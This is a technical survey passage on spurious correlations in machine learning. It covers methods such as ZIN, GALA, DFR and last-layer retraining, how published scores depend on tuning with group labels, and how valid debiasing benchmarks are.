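Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, express a similar result in terms of accuracy. They show that for any learning algorithm, there is a family of distributions on which one predictor always scores 90%, but the algorithm, trained on one member, scores no better than 50% on another. Their proof uses two families that share a training distribution. Any model that beats 50% on every member of one family falls below 50% on some member of the other.

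### The result for graph data

Chen and colleagues studied classifiers for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. The core feature is one part of the graph, for example a functional group, and the spurious attribute is another, such as the molecule's scaffold. They proved that any algorithm given only pooled graphs and labels must fail in one of two worlds like A and B.

Generating new environments doesn't avoid the problem. Some methods combine the estimated core part of one graph with the estimated spurious part of another and keep the first graph's label. Suppose the true core part disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the spurious part 15%. If the method confuses the two, the true core part disagrees with the label 50% of the time in the new graphs, so it carries no information about the label. The spurious part still disagrees only 15% of the time.

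Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions to make learning possible:

- **Variation sufficiency:** The link between the spurious part and the label differs between at least two training environments, while the core part's link stays the same.
- **Variation consistency:** The same part is the better predictor in every training environment.

Variation consistency excludes worlds A and B, where the better predictor changes between environments. Chen and colleagues say it also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but the numbers don't support this. Colour is the better predictor in every environment of both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, so both datasets satisfy the two assumptions, yet they have the same pooled distribution.

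The GALA method divides the training graphs by whether an assistant model classifies them correctly, then looks for the part of the graphs that stays most similar across the two subsets within each class. Its guarantee also requires that, given the label, the spurious parts in one subset carry no information about those in the other. This amounts to assuming that the assistant model has separated the data by the spurious part, which can't be confirmed from pooled data.

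GALA did well on synthetic graphs whether the core part or the spurious part better predicted the label. When the core part agreed with the label 80% of the time and the spurious part 60%, GALA scored 84.3%, compared with 77.3% for ERM. When the rates were 70% and 90%, it scored 72.5%, compared with 42.7%. These results don't contradict the theorem, because no two of the four synthetic datasets had the same rates swapped between the core and spurious parts.

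### When auxiliary information helps

An extra variable $Z$, such as the time or place of each observation, can substitute for known environments. ZIN, the method of Lin and colleagues, trains a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to environments using only $Z$. It looks for the division that makes the current model's features least stable, then trains the model to use features that remain stable. With $H$ for the uncertainty about the label, measured by the lowest achievable loss, $Z$ has to meet two conditions:

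$$H(y \mid v, \rho(Z)) = H(y \mid v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(y \mid s) - H(y \mid s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho, \text{ for each spurious feature } s$$

The first condition means that $Z$ adds no information about the label once the core features are known. The second means that $Z$ can expose every spurious feature as unstable. Under some technical assumptions, the two conditions guarantee that ZIN selects exactly the core features. ZIN fails if either condition is violated.

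In world A, suppose $Z$ is the date and the two environments are two years. Feature 1 leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label whether or not the year is known. Feature 2 also leaves 0.722 bits in the pooled data, but an average of only 0.675 bits when the year is known. This difference of 0.047 bits shows that feature 2 is spurious. In world B, the same calculation shows that feature 1 is spurious.

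EIIL violates the first condition because it can freely assign each example to either environment. It could split the examples by whether feature 1 predicts the label correctly. Feature 1 would then leave no uncertainty about the label within either environment, so it would look unstable even if it were a core feature.

The next table shows results with suitable auxiliary information. The house-price row gives the mean squared error in the worst test period, so lower is better. The first and third rows give percent accuracy in the worst test environment, and the last row gives percent accuracy for African locations.

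| Task | Auxiliary information | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM, supplied environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bias that changes over time | time | 57.3 | 16.8 | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| House prices | year built | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Smiling in CelebA, biased by gender | seven other attributes | 47.6 | 50.5 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| Land cover from satellite data | location | 58.3 | 64.8 | 66.1 | – |

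ZIN's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of $Z$. In a simulation where the bias varied along only one of two coordinates, ZIN's worst accuracy was 77.2% when $Z$ was that coordinate and 16.8% when it was the other, about the same as ERM. On CelebA, using a single extra attribute as $Z$ gave no gain over ERM. For land cover, climate data gave 62.5%, less than location did, because climate helps predict what grows in a place and so violates the first condition.

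A hospital's name could fail for the same reason. If one hospital's doctors diagnose pneumonia more readily from similar X-rays, the name helps predict the label even when the condition of the lungs is known. ZIN could then reject the core feature as unstable.

The guarantee covers feature selection and some linear models, but not deep networks in general. Its assumptions also exclude core features that perfectly determine the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds.

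Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, look for $Z$ within the input itself. Their method, TIVA, searches for features independent of the label and uses them to form environments. For example, a date printed in the corner of a photo might work if it is unrelated to the label but shows when the bias was strong. TIVA needs such features to exist, which they don't in worlds A and B, and it assumes that independence in the data reflects the underlying causal structure. It therefore doesn't contradict the theorem either.

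### What each family of methods assumes

Methods without group labels succeed on benchmarks because they add an assumption that happens to hold there, as Lin and colleagues also argue. They usually assume that the network learns the bias more easily than the core feature. The table lists the assumption behind each family of methods.

| Family | Added assumption | If the core feature is easier to learn |
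|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, hand-made biased model | Researchers know which features carry the bias | Little changes, provided the biased model doesn't receive the core feature |
| Product of experts, weak biased model | A limited model learns only the bias | The main model learns to do without the core feature |
| Reweighting by errors | The first model's errors are mostly bias-conflicting | Extra weight goes to examples where the core feature misleads |
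| Pseudo-attributes from clusters | The spurious attribute separates the features within each class | Clusters may follow the core feature or miss the groups |
| Environment inference | The reference model relies on the bias | The spurious attribute looks invariant |
| Last-layer retraining | The features contain the core feature, and the retraining data don't have the bias | Little changes if people balanced the data, but an algorithm may balance the wrong feature |

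The pooled data of Colored MNIST and MCOLOR show how different methods can make the same mistake. Suppose the first model learns colour, which is wrong for 15% of the images. Counting those images twice lowers colour's agreement with the label from 85% to 74%, while the digit still agrees in 75%, so a second model does better by using the digit. In a product of experts, the biased model already supplies the evidence from colour, so the main model has to supply only the digit's. The centroid rule of NSF would put every image with a misleading colour in the minority if both features registered equally strongly. All three methods remove colour, which is correct for Colored MNIST and wrong for MCOLOR.

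Reweighting does less harm when the core feature is also perfectly reliable, because the first model then makes few errors. In a product of experts, a weak biased model can still remove most of the training signal.

The assumption can also fail when neither feature is clearly easier. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on "staircase" functions, which build complex patterns out of simpler ones. The networks learned parts of the core and spurious features at the same time, so there was no early stage when they had learned only the bias. Qiu and colleagues conclude that methods such as Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure can fail completely in this case.

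The assumption can also fail when correlations are weak. In *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022), colour harmed digit recognition only when it was strongly correlated with the digits.

### Evidence for the assumption

Domain knowledge can replace the assumption about ease of learning. Puli and colleagues destroy the core feature, for example by shuffling the patches of a bird picture or the word order of a sentence, and train the biased model on the result. If the shuffled patches no longer show the bird's shape but still show water, any prediction better than chance must come from something other than shape. The method outperformed ERM on Waterbirds, language inference and chest X-rays, but it requires knowing what to destroy. If the birds' colours distinguish the classes, shuffling leaves part of the core feature intact.

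A few group labels can test whether a debiasing method has helped. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, suggests comparing the debiased model with an ordinary one, since a drop in accuracy on data without the bias indicates that the biased model learned the wrong feature. With 50 labelled examples from a bias-conflicting group, the standard error of an accuracy is at most about 7 points. A sample of this size can reveal a collapse like EIIL's on MCOLOR, where it scored 62 points below ERM, but not the 6-point loss of Learning from Failure.

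Human labels can also show which examples the biased model gets wrong. If all its errors are images with an unusual colour, it evidently relies on colour. Whether it should rely on colour still depends on how the task is defined.

Data from a second source can separate worlds A and B directly. If researchers can measure the two features separately, 100 labelled examples from each environment would put the difference between error rates of 10% and 30% at about 3.6 standard errors. If they can't, Creager and colleagues suggest choosing a reference model whose accuracy drops sharply on validation data with the kind of shift expected in use. Both approaches require the core feature's link with the label to be stable across the sources and the bias's link to vary. For example, comparing X-rays from two hospitals would provide no evidence that a metal token is spurious if both hospitals put the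 same token in the same place.

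## Whether the representation or only the classifier changes

When the background is the bias, a network can stop relying on it in two ways. Its earlier layers can stop computing features that describe the background, or the final layer can ignore those features. The phrase "debiased representation" could mean either. Refitting only the final layer takes much less compute than retraining the network, but if the features still describe the background, anyone who later fits a new final layer to biased data can bring the bias back.

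A probe can help tell the two cases apart. It is a small, usually linear classifier trained to predict a chosen attribute from a network's frozen features. If it does well on new examples, the features contain the attribute in an easily usable form. This doesn't show that the network uses the attribute for its own predictions.

### How a network can ignore a feature it encodes

The final layer adds up the features with one weight each. Suppose a network has two features, where $c = \pm1$ stands for the kind of bird and $s = \pm1$ for the background:

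$$z_1 = c + s, \qquad z_2 = s$$

With weights $(1, 1)$, the score is $c + 2s$, so the background decides every prediction. With weights $(1, -1)$, the score is $c$ and the background has no effect. The features are the same in both cases, and a probe on $z_2$ identifies the background perfectly.

In this example, the final layer needs $z_2$ to ignore the background. If the network computed only $z_1$, every bias-conflicting image would have the value 0, and no final layer could tell a waterbird on land from a landbird on water. Encoding the bias clearly can therefore make it easier for the classifier to subtract. Debiasing methods that act only through the loss, such as product-of-experts training, don't require the main model to erase anything from its features.

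Real networks fit this description fairly closely. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained a probe to predict the background from the features of a network trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. The probe's worst-group accuracy was about 91%, roughly the same as that of a new final layer trained to classify the birds.

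### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced DFR, the method that made this distinction important, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They first checked whether ordinary networks learn anything about the birds. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested it on normal images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

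| Training images with a matching background | Normal test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The third network's training data contained no bias-conflicting images, yet it recognised the birds almost as well as the first when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The two kinds of evidence stay largely separate until the final layer adds them, so changing that layer's weights should be enough to remove the background's influence.

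DFR does this in three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard its final layer and compute the features of a small reweighting set in which every group has the same number of examples.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

The second step needs group labels, which usually come from the validation set. About 500 images were enough for Waterbirds. With 2,048 features, removing the penalty in step 3 lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%.

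The new layer raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds, 41 points on CelebA (to 88.3%) and 9 points on MNLI. These gains closed nearly all of the gap between ERM and group DRO on CelebA and about three quarters of it on MNLI. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each image dataset.

The reweighting set works best if the network hasn't already trained on it. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced examples from the training set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 80.7%. It rose to 89.0% when they removed the blond men from the first stage and used them only to fit the last layer, even though the features then came from less varied data.

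Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) independently found the same thing in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* and attribute it to memorisation. A network that has memorised an image of a waterbird on land can classify it without using features that other waterbirds share, so the new layer learns little from that image. In their plots of Waterbirds features, the rare groups were easier to separate from the common ones among images the network hadn't been trained on.

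### What specialised training adds to the features

If ordinary training already learns the core feature, group DRO may mainly improve the final layer. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways, so that every network got an equally well-chosen final layer. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO before DFR, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it.

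The pattern held across their image and text datasets. Once each network had a new final layer, no specialised method beat ERM by more than one or two points. DFR did not improve the best group DRO runs, except on satellite images, where the new layer also had to adjust to later years. Group DRO had evidently already produced a nearly optimal final layer. ProME's results on Waterbirds are consistent with this, since its invariance penalties made no clear difference once the network had a new final layer.

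Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, also seems to work mainly through the final layer. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR and the highest afterwards.

The choice of network and its pretraining had a much larger effect on the features. ConvNeXt Large, a newer image network pretrained on a larger photo collection, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ordinary training and DFR. Among dozens of networks, those with higher average accuracy generally did better on the worst group after DFR.

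A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, scored 88.2% on Waterbirds with a new final layer, even though its other layers had never trained on that dataset. Most of the bird features therefore came from pretraining, which complicates the claim that ERM learns the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning. CelebA is better evidence for the claim, because Kirichenko and colleagues reached 85.0% on it with a network that had no pretraining.

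### Refitting the last layer without group labels

Several methods try to replace the balanced reweighting set with one that needs no group labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, trains a network with ERM on most of the training data and refits the last layer on the rest. If the first model gives the correct class of example $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the example's weight is

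$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma p_i}$$

where $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of examples in class $y$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ only balances the classes. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $p = 0.1$ gets 42 times the weight of one from the same class with $p = 0.95$. In an illustration with four groups, this setting gave them total weights of 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%, fairly close to the 25% each that group labels would allow. AFR uses no group labels to fit the layer, but its published results use a group-labelled validation set to choose settings such as $\gamma$.

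*Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) introduces SELF, which selects held-out examples on which models disagree. If one model relies on the background more than another, the two should disagree mostly on bias-conflicting images. SELF fits the last layer on half of the validation set without group labels, though its published scores use settings chosen with group labels.

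Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, dispense with group labels for tuning as well. Their method, Evidential Alignment, also leaves the features of an ERM network fixed:

1. Train a last layer that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of the $K$ classes, with a penalty on overconfidence.
2. Compute each example's class probabilities and its uncertainty $u$ from this evidence.
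3. Refit the last layer with equal numbers from each class. Correctly classified examples get a weight of 1 and misclassified ones a weight of $u$. A penalty keeps the new weights close to the old ones.

The formulas for the second step are

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{\sum_j (e_j + 1)}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\sum_j (e_j + 1)}$$

The method fits both layers on half of the validation set and uses the other half to choose settings by worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels.

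Ye and colleagues say that the third step gives misclassified examples more weight, but the printed formula doesn't do this. Since no $e_j$ is negative, $u$ can't exceed 1. For instance, with two classes and evidence of 8 and 0, $u$ is 0.2, so a misclassified example gets a fifth of the weight of a correctly classified one. The main ablation varies class balancing and the two penalties but not this weight, so it doesn't show how much the uncertainty contributes.

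Waterbirds is again an easy test for methods of this kind because its validation set has balanced backgrounds, so taking equal numbers from each class also balances the groups. Evidential Alignment's 92.2% on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that it can find bias-conflicting examples, and its 84.4% on CelebA is more informative.

### A restricted correction, and a second test

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, limit how far the final layer can move. Their method, MARLA, weights held-out examples by $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$, which after rescaling is the AFR weight without the class factor. It then finds the $k$ directions in which the weighted features vary most, collects them in a matrix $V_k$, and adds a correction to the original scores $f(x)$:

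$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top z(x)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the example's feature vector, and $A$ is the only part that training changes. With ten directions and two classes, $A$ has 20 entries, compared with 4,096 weights in a full final layer for ResNet-50. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the whole layer change, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.1% to 82.0% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 56.4% on CheXpert chest X-rays.

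They also tested rival methods without using group labels for training or tuning. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracies, in percent, with published ones. For AFR and SELF, the published figures are the ones Ye and colleagues list.

| Method | Waterbirds, published | Waterbirds, re-test | CelebA, published | CelebA, re-test | MNLI, published | MNLI, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
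| ERM | 72.6 | 69.1 | 47.2 | 57.6 | 67.9 | 66.4 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 89.0 | 88.3 | 73.7 | 74.7 | 63.8 |
| AFR | 90.4 | – | 82.0 | – | 73.4 | – |
| SELF | 93.0 | 77.4 | 83.9 | 43.6 | 70.7 | 20.9 |
| Evidential Alignment | 92.2 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 65.7 | 74.5 | 65.6 |
| MARLA | – | 90.1 | – | 82.8 | – | 69.7 |

Part of the drop for DFR and SELF is expected without group labels. That can't explain the results for Evidential Alignment, which used worst-class accuracy for tuning both times. However, its CheXpert score did not fall. It was 74.5%, compared with 73.6% in the original paper.

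A competing method's developers ran the re-test, and some of the runs look faulty. SELF's average accuracy on CelebA was 56.1%, well below what a model would get by always answering "not blond". The results show that the methods can fail when someone else tunes them without group labels, but probably not how well they could do with more careful tuning.

On GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, refitting the last layer lowered worst-group accuracy, and did so far more without group labels for tuning. ERM scored 93.3%, while AFR, which refits the last layer, scored 87.6% with those labels and 52.7% without them.

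### When the core feature is missing

The final layer can't use a feature that the earlier layers don't compute. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for cases where the earlier layers miss the feature that defines the label. Like Shah and colleagues, they used images of a digit stacked above a car or truck, but in their version the vehicle defined the label and the digit was the spurious attribute. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a probe could recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

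The result was different at 100%. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the digits alone and then fitted a new final layer to the stacked images. This control reached 61.4% on the vehicles. The network trained on the full stacked images did about as well, so it had apparently learned nothing useful about vehicles from its training.

The control also shows that a high probe score can come from general-purpose features and doesn't prove that a network learned the core feature from its training data. When the lower half showed coats and dresses instead of vehicles, the network trained only on digits had a probe score of 92.1%.

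*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a two-layer convolutional network quickly learns the spurious feature while its weights for the core feature hardly change from their random starting values. This resembles gradient starvation, and it means the claim about the last layer can't hold for every network and dataset.

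Retraining only the classifier is not enough on Waterbirds without pretraining. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on its 4,795 images had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and DFR raised it only to 53.9%. The training set was evidently too small for the network to learn good bird features.

Refitting the last layer also only partly reduced image networks' reliance on texture instead of shape. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often a network classified images by shape when shape and texture conflicted. An ordinary ImageNet network did so 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Both changes lowered accuracy on normal photos, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the refitted layer and to 60.3% with full training.

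But retraining more layers can lower worst-group accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last block of layers on the small balanced validation set, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.0%, compared with 88.3% when they retrained only the last layer. Training every layer from scratch gave 77.8% on CelebA and 35.6% on Waterbirds. A few hundred balanced images are enough to train a linear classifier but not a deep network, so these results don't rule out a benefit from adapting earlier layers with more data.

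MARLA leaves the earlier layers frozen, so it doesn't test that possibility. Gourabathina and colleagues state that it can't recover features that are absent or poorly encoded.

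## What published scores depend on

A method can train without group labels and still use them to choose its settings. In Just Train Twice, these settings are the length of the first run, the extra weight $\lambda$, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the stopping point. Liu and colleagues chose them all by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, a quarter as many as the training set. To label the background in those images, someone had to know already that it was the problem.

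### Tuning without group labels

Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters by retuning three methods using average validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
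| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned on average accuracy, all three methods did worse than ordinary training, which scored 72.6% and 47.2% in the same paper. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the three methods, because Liu and colleagues had tuned ordinary training on worst-group accuracy, but it shows that the training algorithm alone doesn't produce the published gains. Tuning on average accuracy typically favoured weaker penalties on large weights and more epochs, and reweighting works poorly when a network can fit every training example.

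A small number of group labels can be enough to select a model, though selection from very few examples of a group is partly luck. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%, but with a twentieth it fell to 76.0%. If that smaller set had the same group proportions as the test set, only about seven images showed a waterbird on land, so each one changed the group's accuracy by about 15 points. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set gave 82.2%, slightly better than the full set, although those 993 images would include only about nine blond men.

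Researchers still commonly use group labels to choose models. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) list which methods use group labels in training and which use them in validation. They state that all the methods they compare rely on group information for the final choice of model, including those designed to work without it. Their own method uses group labels in training as well.

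### The same method in different hands

Park and colleagues also reprint worst-group accuracies from SubpopBench, a 2023 benchmark suite that tests many methods with the same code. The next table compares these accuracies with those in the Just Train Twice paper.

| Method | Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues | Waterbirds, SubpopBench | CelebA, Liu and colleagues | CelebA, SubpopBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
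| ERM | 72.6 | 69.1 | 47.2 | 62.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 75.2 | 77.2 | 53.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 72.0 | 81.1 | 70.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

Just Train Twice beats ERM on Waterbirds by 14 points in one set of results and by 3 in another. On CelebA, Learning from Failure goes from 30 points above ERM in the first set to almost 10 below it in the second. Both sets come from models selected with group labels, so the use of those labels can't explain the differences. The range of settings searched and the details of training are more likely causes. Results also vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points for Just Train Twice on CelebA.

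### Substitutes for group labels in validation

The simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one class. *Change is Hard* (2023), the paper behind SubpopBench, describes three ways of selecting a model. If the attributes are known in both training and validation, the researchers select by worst-group accuracy on the test set to find the best score each method could reach. If the attributes are known only in validation, the researchers use worst-group validation accuracy. If the attributes are unknown in both, the classes are the only groups left, so worst-group validation accuracy becomes worst-class validation accuracy.

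How well selecting models by worst-class accuracy works depends on the validation data. Suppose model A recognises 92% of blond women and 40% of blond men, while model B recognises 88% and 80%, and both do better on people who are not blond. With CelebA's proportions, where men make up 5.7% of blond people, A scores 89.0% on the blond class and B scores 87.5%. Worst-class accuracy therefore selects A, even though A's worst-group accuracy is half of B's. If the validation set had as many blond men as blond women, the scores would be 66% and 84%, and B would be selected. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced in this way, so results on it make worst-class accuracy look more reliable than it is.

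The possible loss is large. Without group labels for validation, EIIL lost 36 points on CelebA.

A second substitute is to guess the groups in the validation set too, as XRM does with almost no loss of accuracy on average. However, these guesses rely on the same assumption as the training method. If the algorithm treats the core feature as the bias, the validation groups will contain the same error, and selection will favour the model that ignores the core feature. A good score on guessed groups is therefore not independent evidence that debiasing worked.

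### Scores that come from the test set's design

Some test sets give a higher score to a model that reverses the bias than to one that ignores it. On two-colour Colored MNIST, where the test set reverses most of the colours, Learning from Failure scored 90.0% by reversing the bias, while a model that recognised every digit perfectly would score 75%.

Group accuracies can reveal this even when the average looks plausible. On a similar dataset, Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 74.0% for Learning from Failure and 74.1% for their own method. But the worst-group accuracy was 4.1% for Learning from Failure and 73.6% for their method. The two large groups, in which colour contradicts the label, each make up about 45% of the test set. If Learning from Failure had scored 4.1% on one of them, its average could not have exceeded 57%. The 4.1% must therefore come from a small group,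 in which colour matches the label, so the model had probably learned to use colour in reverse.

Tuning on the test set makes such results more likely because it can select settings that exploit the reversal. Clark and colleagues, for example, used test data to choose the strength of their entropy penalty.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Even well-tuned scores may not carry over from one dataset to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that SubpopBench had published for 22 methods. Results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and results on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image dataset, were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

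These published scores came from SubpopBench's first setting, which selects models on the test set. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy, LISA, which trains on blends of two examples, replaced DFR as the best method on Waterbirds.

They then asked which benchmarks are worth trusting. They examined eight from SubpopBench, along with two new ones built as checks, and proposed three criteria:

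- **ERM failure:** Ordinary training should do worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power:** Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity:** The benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

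The third criterion needs a definition of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic $K$ that represents how much harder the spurious correlation makes the task:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}} \mid X^{\text{WG}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

$X^{\text{WG}}$ and $Y^{\text{WG}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst group in the test set. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinary model, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same type of model trained with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. For an image of a waterbird on land, if the reweighted model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary model gives it 0.3, the log ratio is $\ln(0.8/0.3) \approx 0.98$. $K$ is high when discouraging the use of the bias helps the worst group a lot, and near zero when the group is hard for some other reason.

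Counting how often the attribute and label occur together would miss part of this, because a network that receives only grey images can't use colour, however strongly colour correlates with the label. $K$ accounts for this because it depends on the models. In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, $K$ rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

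Bell and colleagues plotted each benchmark's agreement with the others against the difference in $K$. Convergent validity is how steeply agreement falls as that difference grows. The table shows most of the results, with the first two criteria in percentage points.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
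| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | class-balanced loss |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | group DRO |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | resampling |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | classifier retraining |
| MNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | group DRO |

ImageNetBG met none of the criteria. Ordinary training does about equally well on all its groups, so there is no failure to repair. MNLI, which many papers use to test debiasing, met the first two but not the third. Bell and colleagues stress that they are criticising this use of MNLI, not the dataset, which was created for a different purpose.

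The result for MNLI is less well supported than the one for ImageNetBG. $K$ depends on the type of network, and Bell and colleagues acknowledge that values for BERT and ResNet can't be compared. Only two of their benchmarks consist of text, and the single comparison between them isn't enough to fit a slope, so the result for MNLI must also rest on comparisons with image datasets.

### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

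Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate $K$ for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new problem. They compared it with using group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and with using resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones.

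Choosing a method based on the closest benchmark gave better results than resampling on five of the eight datasets, but the gains were small. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from around the world, worst-group accuracy was 59.3% with the method chosen this way, 58.8% with resampling and 58.7% with group DRO. On MetaShift, the method chosen this way was LISA, which scored 72.3%, while resampling scored 80.0%. Because of this one large loss, the average over the eight datasets was about half a point lower than with resampling alone.

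More basically, $K$ requires group labels, both to find the worst group and to train the reweighted model, and noisy attribute labels make it less reliable. Researchers therefore can't calculate $K$ when they don't know the bias. If they do have the labels, they could use them for group DRO or resampling, which were among the four methods with consistently high scores. This makes the study more useful for judging benchmarks than for choosing a method when the bias is unknown.

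### A 2026 test with very few exceptions

Most benchmarks have enough bias-conflicting validation examples to tune a method. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when there are too few. They built two versions of each of four image datasets, with only 800 training and 200 validation images per version. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. A ninth dataset, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural bias, which is that larger follicles tend to be more mature.

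Average validation accuracy did not reveal the problem. In the Camelyon17 dataset, the task is to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose equipment produces different colour casts. On the version with the stronger bias, an ordinary network scored 99.0% on the validation set but 9.2% on the worst group in the test set.

Delzer and Bender then corrected the same biased networks with five methods. Group DRO and DFR were the baselines. P-ClArC removes the direction in feature space that represents the spurious attribute, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses a generative model to edit each image just enough to change the network's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

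The following figures are averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the published results with true group labels.

| Method | Group labels | Average over groups (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | no | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| DFR | yes | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | yes | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | yes | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | no, but a teacher | 84.1 | 63.4 |

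CFKD had the best average over groups on six of the nine datasets, but it also had the most help, from a teacher network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Bender co-developed CFKD, so this is not an independent test. DFR was at a disadvantage because it is meant to use held-out data but here had to reuse training images, only eight per group on most datasets. The networks also had no pretraining, so their features may have been poor to begin with.

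Model selection can be unreliable when a validation group contains few images. With two images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one model's true accuracy on the group is 60% and another's is 80%. If their errors are independent, the better model gets the higher validation score only 46% of the time. Delzer and Bender found that some methods did better with noisy group labels than with correct ones, which they attribute to unreliable model selection.

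The noisy labels came from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heatmaps showing which image regions influenced each prediction. It produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. It failed on both versions of the hair-colour task, where the spurious attribute, gender, consists of many visual cues.

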